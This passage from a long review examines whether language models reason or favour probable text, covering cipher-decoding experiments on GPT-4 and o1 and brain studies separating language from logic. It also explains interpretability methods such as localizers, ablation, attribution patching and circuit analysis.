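Both models applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, 9x/5 + 32, more accurately when the prompt mentioned temperature, even though the prompt gave the formula either way. This suggests that their skill was partly tied to the setting where they had learned it. But an uninformative opening sentence ("In this task, you must return an answer based on an input") also helped considerably, and McCoy and colleagues had no specific explanation for that.

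The probability of the prompt affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer did, as predicted. Among four text-rewriting tasks, it significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy only on rot-13 encoding. The effect on birthdays was large because a birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the fact has to have been in the model's training data.

Some errors did not favor more common words. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as a sentence about "decryption", a rarer word than "decision". The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and that seems to have affected the answer's wording.

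*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy, so the effect is not limited to one company's models. It is harder to establish that next-word prediction causes the effect. All these models had some training beyond text prediction, and the researchers estimated how common each task was from public collections of web text. They did not train models on different data to see whether the pattern of errors changed. The evidence for causation is that the researchers used their argument to predict a varied set of results, several of which would be surprising without it.

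### What happens in a chain of thought

Each step in decoding a cipher is easy, so writing out the intermediate steps might remove the problem. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. The models decoded seven-letter words one letter at a time, for all 25 possible shifts. The answers ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

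A chain of thought raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32%, from near zero on most shifts. Accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely.

Prabhakar and colleagues recorded whether the letters in the chain were right as well as whether the final word was. Their counts for GPT-4, out of 100 words in each row, show where the difference arose:

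| Cipher | Type of answer | All letters in the chain right | Final word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Likely | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-13 | Unlikely | 16 | 26 |
| Rot-4 | Likely | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-4 | Unlikely | 21 | 8 |

GPT-4 worked out the letters about equally well for likely and unlikely words. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from the last step, where it joined the letters into a word. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a chain that yields S, T, A, Z. A model that favors probable text may write "STAY" instead, which corrects a mistake if the word was "STAY" but introduces one if it was "STAZ". In rot-13, 55 of the 84 faulty chains for likely words still ended in the right answer. In rot-4, 14 of the 21 correct chains for unlikely words ended in a wrong answer.

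The size of the shift also affected accuracy, which fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. A shift of 25 backwards is the same as a shift of 1 forwards, so this pattern would be expected if the model decodes each letter in several unwritten steps, each with some chance of error. Accuracy jumped at 13, which needs the most steps but is the most common shift in web text. In a statistical analysis, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps each had a significant effect.

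Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". In support of the reasoning part, GPT-4 was almost perfect when they replaced the letters with numbers, which turned the same shifts into plain arithmetic. It could evidently do the calculation the cipher needs, but did not apply it reliably to letters. The argument about priors also does not explain why errors increase with the number of steps, unless it is combined with a separate account of noise.

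### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on the preview version of o1, a reasoning model for which next-word prediction was not the only major influence on behaviour. It did much better than earlier models, but the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy in all four tasks where they tested this. On ciphers, o1 was right 47% of the time for the least likely answers and 92% of the time for the most likely. Reasoning training raised accuracy for both groups on this task but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4.

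Task rarity affected o1 much less than it had affected earlier models. On the original tests, o1 was about as accurate on the rare version of each task as on the common one. For example, its accuracy was 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. Since scores this high could hide a difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 more accurately than rot-12 when the answers were unlikely sentences.

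OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but discloses its length in tokens. The model used more tokens when the answer was improbable. On the cipher and acronym tasks, it also used far more tokens for the rare versions than for the common ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same. This did not happen on the other three tasks. Longer chains may mean that a problem is harder for the model. They may also reflect sensible caution, because a model that decodes a message and gets nonsense has good reason to check its work.

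McCoy and colleagues mention two possible sources of the remaining effect. The model might favour probable text as it writes, as GPT-4 did when it put letters together, or it might prefer a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer. They could not test either idea because they had no access to the chains. They suggest that adding modules that execute code might help.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on a reasoning model released in 2025 or 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper about generating prompts, comes closest. It tested OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, on Prabhakar and colleagues' cipher words with all 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, the model decoded 98.4% of the 625 words, so rare shifts can have had little effect on its accuracy. But the test used only the most probable group of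 words, so we can't tell whether improbable answers would have lowered the score.

*CipherBank* (2025) offers indirect evidence. It reports that models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often made mistakes when decoding names. Names are less predictable than ordinary words, so this fits the argument, but the test did not vary the answer's probability while keeping everything else the same.

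Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a prior directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so the likelihood is the same for all 26 candidates (including no shift), and any consistent preference must come from something other than the strings. All three models had clear preferences. The larger Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the Caesar cipher. These were not reasoning models, and the experiment did not show how such preferences combine with real evidence. The models might also prefer certain numbers for reasons unrelated to ciphers.

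### From ciphers to logic

The argument must be applied to logic with some care, because the text that models learn from is less reliable there. A model that learned perfectly from correct examples of a cipher would decode perfectly, and the prior would stop mattering. But written arguments contain fallacies, and learning them more exactly can entrench an error, as in the earlier example about Mary. McCoy and colleagues' argument explains errors that arise when a model has learned a task imperfectly, which is separate from the simpler point that models imitate human mistakes.

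The argument applies most directly when a model has to write the conclusion itself. In the earlier syllogism about birds, the valid conclusion "penguins can fly" is an improbable sentence, so a model that is unsure of the inference should tend to write something more familiar. The argument might also explain why Eisape and colleagues' base models hardly ever answered "nothing follows". People who write down two premises usually draw a conclusion from them, so "nothing follows" is probably rare in text. But the prompt was also partly responsible, and the researchers did not measure how common the answer is.

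Rare kinds of problems should also be harder. McCoy and colleagues regard Wu and colleagues' results on unusual versions of tasks, such as addition in base 9, as a special case of their own findings. Changes in wording should also affect accuracy, even though they don't change an argument's validity. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written as digits, but 17% of the time when they were written as words in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD").

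It is less clear that the argument explains belief bias. In most tests of it, the model reads a complete syllogism and answers "valid" or "invalid". The conclusion, believable or not, is part of the prompt, and McCoy and colleagues found that the prompt's probability usually has little effect. The prior for the word "valid" is the same whether the syllogism is about penguins or chemists. Explaining why models accept believable conclusions more often requires the further assumption that words of approval tend to follow plausible statements in the training text, which may well be true.

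The argument does predict a general preference for one of the two answers in such tests. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' uncorrected results, in which several models called every syllogism valid.

Other failures in logic seem to have different causes. In a ZebraLogic puzzle, text that puts Eric in the first house is about as probable as text that puts him in the second. The prior hardly favours any arrangement, so it cannot explain why accuracy collapses on large puzzles. Small errors that accumulate over many steps, like the noise in Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment, are a better explanation. The prior also does not directly explain the proofs in which Saparov and He's models took valid but unhelpful steps. It could do so only if those steps were more common in text than the helpful ones, which someone would have to measure.

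GPT-5's perfect score on syllogisms made of random strings fits the argument, because the prior should not affect a model that applies a rule almost exactly. But it fits equally well with the view that the prior never had much effect on how models answer syllogisms.

A direct test would ask the model to write conclusions to arguments with the same logical form, and vary how common each conclusion is in text independently of whether it is true. True statements are usually more common than false ones, but "no teaspoon is a mountain" is true and almost never written, while "lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false and often written. If models did better with the lightning conclusion, the cause would be the probability of the text, whereas if they did better with the teaspoon one, it would be their knowledge of the world.

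### Human readers and near-perfect scores

People also rely on what is probable. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. They think people decoding the sentence about the owl might well write "own" too. They expect probability to affect people less than models on most of the tasks, because someone who can decode one shift can apply the same procedure to any other. But they did not test people, so this is a guess.

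If people made the same errors, the experiments would be weak evidence that models reason worse than people. They would still support the argument from Bayes' rule, which applies to any system that is uncertain and knows what is common. But they would give less reason to single out next-word prediction as the cause, since people also learn in other ways.

The argument may also be hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, so when a model scores close to 100% on both, they can say the test was too easy. For o1, they rightly went on to build harder tests, and found the predicted differences. A model that made many mistakes, but equally often on likely and unlikely answers, would be evidence against their claim. If a model is nearly perfect on both, the effect may still exist but matters little in practice for that task.

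A low score can be misleading for other reasons. Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a system does in a particular test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini decoded 98.4% of the words with one prompt but scored 24.6% with another, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format. McCoy and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing likely and unlikely answers under the same prompt.

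High scores can mislead users if the test contains few improbable answers, and the model's own difficulty ratings may not reveal this. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen questions on counting, article swapping and rot-10 that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. When asked to rate how difficult each question was for itself, from 1 to 10, GPT-4 answered 1 for all fifteen.

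## Why would mastering language not bring mastery of reasoning?

McCoy and colleagues attribute language models' errors to how developers train the models. Mahowald and colleagues start from the human brain, where language and reasoning depend on different areas, and argue that a system can master a language without learning to reason well. The evidence that these abilities are separate in adults is strong. But this doesn't show that text is a poor source for learning logic, because people use both abilities when they write.

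### Two kinds of competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use language into two parts. The first, formal linguistic competence, is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. "Formal" here refers to linguistic form, not to formal logic. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. They also know exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days in New York", which is acceptable even though "a days" is wrong.

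Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it develops, and understanding other people. Logic is therefore part of functional competence. For example, a model needs formal competence to treat "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" as good English. It needs functional competence to infer from that sentence that the semantics have improved when told that the syntax has, and some models did this poorly.

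Mahowald and colleagues describe two fallacies that come from confusing language with thought. The first is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thinking. This mistake is natural because, until recently, all fluent language came from people. Some users credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence. The second is to assume that anything bad at thinking must be bad at language. Critics make this mistake when they cite a language model's poor common sense as proof that it models human language badly.

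The assumption that anyone good at language is good at thinking is logically equivalent to the assumption that anyone bad at thinking is bad at language, because each is the contrapositive of the other. A single system that is good at language but bad at thinking would refute both. People who have lost language but still think well don't contradict either assumption, although they provide some of the most striking evidence that the two abilities are separate.

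### The models of 2023

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 had largely mastered formal competence in English. One model, trained on about as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. Models also handled some very rare constructions, such as "surprising though I know it may be", a type that appeared only 58 times in a corpus of 7 billion sentences. The models learned this by predicting words, without any special training in grammar.

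Functional competence was less even. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still had trouble with large numbers. Improvements often came from fine-tuning, human feedback or outside tools such as calculators. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone did not seem to be enough for functional competence.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-5 judged nearly every type of syllogism correctly in Dong and colleagues' test. But GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so its success is compatible with the view that functional competence needs more than word prediction. Eisape and colleagues' results with base models are harder to reconcile with that view, because those models were trained only to predict words, yet the best of them were more accurate than people on syllogisms that have a valid conclusion.

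In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on language could "in principle" acquire much of functional competence, which includes reasoning, partly because language helps people to develop other abilities. Babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a label for them, and children who gain access to language late are slower to develop social reasoning. Among adults, knowing specific number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers. Mahowald and colleagues therefore claim that good language does not guarantee good reasoning, but not that language can't teach it.

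### How researchers find the language network

Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The exact position of the language areas varies from person to person, so averaging many brains can blur them into neighbouring areas. To avoid this, researchers first give each participant a short task called a localizer, in which the participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The researchers mark the areas that respond more to the sentences, and can then measure how those areas respond to a different task, such as logic.

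The areas found this way form the language network, which usually lies in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and to both word meanings and grammar. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, argue that every typical adult brain has one. Researchers can also find the network without a localizer, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* (2020) used this method and found a similar network across people and tasks. The network responded to meaningful sentences, while neighbouring networks hardly did.

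The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that are active during many kinds of difficult task. Damage to it tends to lower scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Mahowald and colleagues attributed logic, mathematics and understanding computer code to this network.

### Separating logic from grammar

Logic tests usually involve reading, so the language network will be active whether or not it does any of the reasoning. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, dealt with this by giving 15 students with no training in logic two tasks that used the same sentences. In one task the students judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise, and in the other they only judged whether the sentences were grammatical. Subtracting brain activity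 in the grammar task from activity in the inference task should remove the effects of reading.

Half of the 32 arguments depended on logical words, as in "If both X and Z then not Y", which implies "If Y then either not X or not Z". The other half depended on who did what to whom, as in "It was X that Y saw Z take", which implies "Z was seen by Y taking X". The students correctly judged 75% of the logical arguments and 90% of the linguistic ones.

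The linguistic arguments increased activity in the traditional language areas, including Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. The logical arguments did not, but they increased activity in two frontal areas that the linguistic arguments left unaffected. Both kinds of argument also activated some of the same frontal and parietal areas, which Monti and colleagues think support working memory and other general functions.

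Imaging shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in part of Broca's area, and tested 15 people on similar arguments before and after. Accuracy fell by 5.3% on the linguistic arguments and rose by 12.1% on the logical ones, relative to the earlier scores. The difference between the two changes was significant, but more than two-thirds of it came from the improvement in logic, which may be due to practice. With so few people, practice could also have hidden a small harmful effect on logic. Pulses to one of the frontal areas that Monti and colleagues had linked to logic did not significantly impair logical reasoning.

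Coetzee and colleagues describe other experiments, by Reverberi and colleagues, that found activity in Broca's area during deduction with simple "if … then" problems and syllogisms. Monti and colleagues suggest that people can solve very simple arguments by matching patterns, especially after repeated practice with feedback. They also point out that some experiments measured brain activity only once the conclusion appeared, when participants might already have done most of the reasoning.

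Language areas may also influence how people judge arguments about familiar subjects. Coetzee and colleagues summarise a study by Tsujii and colleagues in which magnetic pulses to part of the left frontal language area made people worse at syllogisms whose logic agreed with their beliefs, but not at those where logic and belief conflicted. The usual advantage for believable conclusions therefore disappeared. This suggests that language areas contribute to belief bias, even if they play no part in working out what follows from the premises.

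### Rules, conditionals and puzzles

In the most thorough study so far, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (July 2026), Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned 29 adults and used a localizer to find each person's language network. Different subsets of the adults did three reasoning tasks, each with an easier version for comparison.

In the first task, participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule, and participants applied it to two more lists. Comparing the two stages separates discovering the rule from applying it.

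The second task used short arguments about coloured blocks, which Kean and colleagues call syllogisms. The easy ones required modus ponens and the hard ones modus tollens. Half used ordinary words and half made-up ones ("If the tep is ag…"). In the third task, participants picked the odd one out from four geometric patterns. The answer was obvious at a glance in the easy sets, while the hard sets required reasoning about the relations between shapes.

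The table gives the extra activity in the language network, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal, and shows whether the multiple demand network also responded.

| Comparison | People | Extra activity in the language network | Multiple demand network more active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences or made-up words | 29 | 1.55 | Not part of this comparison |
| Discovering or applying a rule | 17 | 0.26 | Yes |
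| Hard or easy syllogisms | 23 | −0.04 | No |
| Hard or easy patterns | 17 | 0.15 | Yes |

Discovering a rule had a small but statistically significant effect on the language network, about a sixth as large as the effect of reading sentences. The other two reasoning tasks had no significant effect, even though participants were slower and made more errors on the hard versions.

Comparing hard and easy syllogisms would miss any contribution to reasoning that the language network made equally to both. But Kean and colleagues also found that the network responded about as strongly to the syllogisms as to sentences of similar length that contained no logic. This makes such a contribution less likely, because it is what one would expect if the network was only processing their language.

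Hard syllogisms did not increase activity in the multiple demand network either, but they did activate other frontal and parietal areas. This conflicts with the account by Mahowald and colleagues, which cited a study of algebra as its evidence about logic. Two of them, Joshua Tenenbaum and Evelina Fedorenko, also worked on the new study. The new result is still consistent with a separation between language and logic, but it suggests that reasoning is more than one ability. Discovering a rule and deducing a conclusion appear to use different parts of the brain, so a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

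### Two patients with severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Kean and colleagues tested two men, S.A. and G.S., aged 78 and 50, who had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas. Both did no better than chance on several tests of grammar. They could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could plausibly have splashed the other.

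Both patients did well at reasoning. S.A. discovered 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. discovered 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a group of 40 people without brain damage. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language* (2026), they could also explain the rules with gestures or sketches.

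Two patients are enough to show that an adult can do this kind of reasoning without working grammar. People with such severe aphasia are rare, and a milder case would be less informative because the patient might be reasoning with what remained of the language network. But the scores don't rule out some loss of reasoning ability, because both men may have been well above average before their injuries.

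Neither patient did the syllogism task, because it requires reading. The number task mainly tests how well people discover rules, and the pattern test mixes discovery with deduction. So the evidence that pure deduction doesn't need language comes mostly from healthy people, and Kean and colleagues call for deduction tests that use no words.

Some patients have good language but poor reasoning, like a fluent model that reasons badly. Coetzee and colleagues cite people with damage near the middle of the frontal lobes who did badly at deduction despite top scores on standard language tests. Mahowald and colleagues mention people with semantic dementia, who can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange. These cases are closer to the claim about models than the better-known cases of aphasia, because they show good language without good thinking.

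### Objections to the separation

Some researchers doubt that language and thought are so distinct. In several studies, people with more severe aphasia also did worse on reasoning tests. Kean and colleagues reply that the areas for language and reasoning lie close together and a stroke can easily damage both. This explanation is reasonable, because a link between two deficits can have many causes. But if reasoning depends on language, it is hard to explain how a patient with severely damaged language can reason normally.

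Other evidence comes from asking people to do something verbal, such as repeating words, while they work on a task that doesn't involve language. This often makes them worse at the task. But any second task might be distracting, so a fair experiment also needs an equally difficult non-verbal task as a distraction. Kean and colleagues add that repeating syllables mainly uses brain areas for producing and perceiving speech, which are distinct from the language network. They know of no study of either kind that clearly shows people thinking with words or grammar, though they don't rule out that one could.

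Forkel and Hagoort (2024) raise a more basic objection, about what counts as language, in *Redefining language networks*. They call the idea of a single language network "a misconception" and emphasise the role of deeper structures such as the thalamus, and of the cerebellum at the back of the brain. They also note that understanding language takes more than decoding sentences. Someone who says "It is cold in here" may want a listener to close the window, and recognising this requires understanding other people's intentions.

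If language includes everything people need for conversation, it includes reasoning, and the two can't be separate. The disagreement is then mostly about definitions. Mahowald and colleagues would class the hint about the window as functional competence, and they agree that it uses several brain systems. Monti and colleagues similarly noted in 2009 that, under a definition of language broad enough to include choosing what to say, almost any brain area involved in thinking would be a language area.

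Forkel and Hagoort's criticism of the localizer is harder to dismiss. They argue that comparing sentences with made-up words is better at finding areas involved in grammar than areas involved in meaning. Kean and colleagues measured five frontal and temporal areas, but the 2020 study of connected activity found additional language regions elsewhere, including some in the upper frontal lobe. If those regions also responded to hard syllogisms, logic and language would overlap more than the table suggests.

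Murphy and Woolnough (2024) object in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences* that Fedorenko and colleagues rely too much on fMRI and treat the language network as "monolithic". The fMRI signal changes over seconds, so it could miss a brief contribution from one small area. Electrodes inside the skull can record much faster activity. For *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading* (2023), Woolnough, Donos and colleagues used them to study patients as they read. Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, maintains in *The internal architecture of language* (2024) that the whole network responds to grammar and that no single part is its centre.

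Kean and colleagues accept that fMRI might miss brief activity in the language network and that recordings from inside the brain could reveal it. But such activity would not explain how S.A. and G.S. reasoned so well with much of that network destroyed. Language areas may sometimes contribute to reasoning in healthy people, but the patients are good evidence that at least some kinds of reasoning do not require those areas.

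### Learning to reason

Both patients had used language normally into their forties. They may have learned to reason partly through conversation, reading and school, and kept the ability after losing language. Kean and colleagues say that their study does not address how children learn to reason.

Evidence from children is mixed. One study that Kean and colleagues cite suggests that infants who can't yet speak can already reason by elimination, ruling out one option and inferring the other. Other studies found that children as old as two and a half failed simple tests of this kind. Those children may have needed more language, or they may have understood the logic but lacked the memory and self-control the tests required.

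Coetzee and colleagues mention the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children use language as a scaffold to acquire other abilities, such as logic, which later become independent of it. If this is right, adults' brains would look just as Kean and colleagues found them, even if nobody could learn much logic without language.

This gap matters for the comparison with models because the question about text-only training is what a system can learn from language, while studies of adults mostly address what the brain does after it has learned. Evidence that language helps children reason would not prove that text is enough for a model, because children also learn by seeing, acting and talking to people. But it would weaken the argument from the human brain that text is not enough.

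### From brains to models

Mahowald and colleagues present the brain as the motivation for their distinction, and they don't offer a proof about models. Readers who use their paper to explain poor logic in text-only models, as Sileo does, need an argument with three steps:

1. In people, language and reasoning depend on different brain systems.
2. Next-word prediction teaches a model to do what the language network does.
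3. Next-word prediction does not teach it to do what the reasoning systems do.

The human studies support the first step. For the second, Mahowald and colleagues cite the models' command of grammar and the finding that a model's internal activity can predict how the human language network will respond to new sentences. This similarity suggests that models have learned something like what the language network does, but they may have learned other things too.

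The conclusion depends on the third step, which the brain studies don't support. Text is a product of the whole brain. When someone writes a proof, the reasoning systems help to determine which sentence comes next, and the language network puts it into words. The separation of language and logic in the brain therefore does not imply that text contains no logic, just as handwritten sentences contain grammar even though the brain areas that control the hand are different from the language network.

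Predicting text can require some logic. Suppose a passage reads, "If Ann is in Paris, she is not in Rome. She is in Rome, so she is…" Both "in Paris" and "not in Paris" would be grammatical, so a model that had learned only grammar could not determine which was more likely. If most writers drew the valid conclusion, learning to draw it would lower the model's loss. Brain scans can't show how often real text provides such examples, or whether a network can learn a general rule from them.

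The human language network has not learned logic, even though it also encounters a great deal of language and is sensitive to how predictable each word is. It has little need to learn logic because it works alongside other systems that already reason, whereas a language model has to make all its predictions with one network. According to Mahowald and colleagues, the human language network also appears not to track structure beyond a single clause. An argument spreads over several sentences, and a language model can use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one.

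Another reason for the separation, Kean and colleagues suggest, is that natural language is vague and ambiguous. "Every student read a book" leaves open whether they all read the same one, but a logical formula has to specify this. Language may therefore be a poor medium for exact reasoning, in machines as well as people. Yet models often reason better when they write a chain of thought, usually in ordinary language. This is consistent with Kean and colleagues' view that people use words, digits and diagrams to store intermediate results. A model might likewise use its chain as notes for calculations that are not themselves in words.

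It is also harder to separate language from reasoning in a model's test results than in a person's. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can give a patient with aphasia a task without words, whereas they test a language model through text. The model may succeed by exploiting patterns in the wording, or fail because the wording misled it. Rewriting the problems helps but does not fully solve this. Van Dijk and colleagues also note that people make many logical errors without anyone concluding that they can't think, so a few failures should not settle whether a model can.

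The McGovern Institute describes ChatGPT and Claude as trained entirely on text, yet able to simulate some human reasoning convincingly. But their developers also train them using feedback on their answers, so their success does not show how much of this reasoning came from predicting existing text.

### Proposals for modular models

Mahowald and colleagues speculate that models would benefit from separate mechanisms for language and thought, like those in the brain. One of the two ways they describe to achieve this is architectural modularity, in which developers build the separation into the system. For example, a language model might translate a question into code and leave another program, such as a solver, to compute the answer.

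In emergent modularity, developers train the whole system together and let specialised parts form. They can encourage this through the network's design. For instance, a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so different sub-networks can specialise in different work. Researchers would need to study the internal circuits of current models to determine whether they already separate language from reasoning in this way.

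The brain is modular and handles both language and reasoning well, so modularity is a sensible design to try, but this one example doesn't show that it is necessary. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without separate modules could in theory behave the same way, but they recommend building them in as perhaps the safest route to humanlike language use. Kean and colleagues leave open whether the demands of the tasks make separation inevitable or whether it is an accident of evolution, and they suggest using neural networks to find out.

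## Do language and reasoning use separate parts of a language model?

Researchers can look for separate language and reasoning systems more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can read and change any number inside the model while it runs. They have found a partial separation in models that nobody designed to have one. But the clearest results come from large instruction-tuned models, and the experiments have included very little deductive logic.

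Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A unit, or neuron, is a single number that the model computes as it processes text, and its activation is the value it takes for a particular prompt.

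### Localizers for models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested language models with the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded every number, or unit, in the output of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units. They labelled a unit language-selective if it was among the 1% whose activations were most reliably higher for sentences than for made-up words.

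They then set these units to zero in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", the altered Mistral model continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were set to zero instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing 0.125% of the units, chosen for their language selectivity, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units made little difference.

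Small sets of language-selective units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets did. If the resemblance that Mahowald and colleagues describe is concentrated in some of the units, others may have different functions. But AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the ten models.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise these ablations. A unit's activation is rarely zero, so setting it to zero gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. The model may then fail even if the unit's information was unimportant. A few outlier units also have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding these activations can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer selected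 such units.

This suspicion may be overstated, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test. The test compares the difference in a unit's activation between sentences and non-words with how much that activation varies, so a large activation alone doesn't give a unit a high rank. But the criticism of zeroing still applies, and nobody can tell whether a model that writes only "fool" could still reason.

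The method has since worked poorly for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic in 16 models, five of which also process images. Zeroing these units lowered mathematics scores no more than zeroing random ones. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least responsive units lowered scores the most. Zeroing the arithmetic units also impaired reasoning about other people's beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for that kind of reasoning.

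Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with a larger set of 1,400 test items. In 20 models, removing units selected for reasoning about minds lowered scores both on that reasoning and on working out what a speaker means. Mahowald and colleagues class both abilities as functional competence, so they would expect some overlap between the two. But scores on understanding speakers did not fall reliably more than scores on general language tests, so this is weak evidence for a separation from language.

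### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

A localizer finds units that respond during a task, but a unit can respond without contributing to the answer. Attribution patching looks for both properties. It starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is". Researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activations. They also choose a score for the answer, such as the model's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is". (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.)

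The direct way to test a neuron is to run the first prompt again, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the second prompt, and see how far the score falls. This is activation patching. It avoids the trouble with zeros, because the replacement is a value the neuron really takes. But a model such as Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million neurons inside its MLPs, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

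attribution of neuron i = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂m/∂zᵢ.

Here z is the activation and m is the score. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is also zero.

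The formula assumes that the score changes linearly, which is often inaccurate, so researchers need to check the chosen neurons by replacing their activations. Minimal pairs also hide whatever the two prompts have in common. Both prompts are English sentences with almost the same words, so neurons that help to read English will have similar activations for both, and attributions near zero. This helps to isolate one ability, much as Monti and colleagues isolated logic by subtracting a grammar task, but the model may still need a neuron with a low attribution to do the task.

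### Circuits in base models

Ablation can show that a part is necessary for a task, but not that researchers have found every necessary part. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can reproduce the whole model's behaviour on a task. They treated attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, then ranked the edges with a more accurate version of attribution patching.

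To test a circuit, they ran the original prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its activations from the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_full − m_altered).

If the full model scores 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

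The study used five base models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, so its results are the most direct evidence here about text-only training. Five tasks tested formal linguistic competence: verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", the use of words such as "ever", categories ("Roses are a type of…") and plurals of invented words. The other five tested functional competence: tracking who received an object, tracking what was in a box, tracking which colour something was, naming capital cities, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18…" with a later year. Only the task about years counts as formal reasoning, and none of the ten tasks tests deduction.

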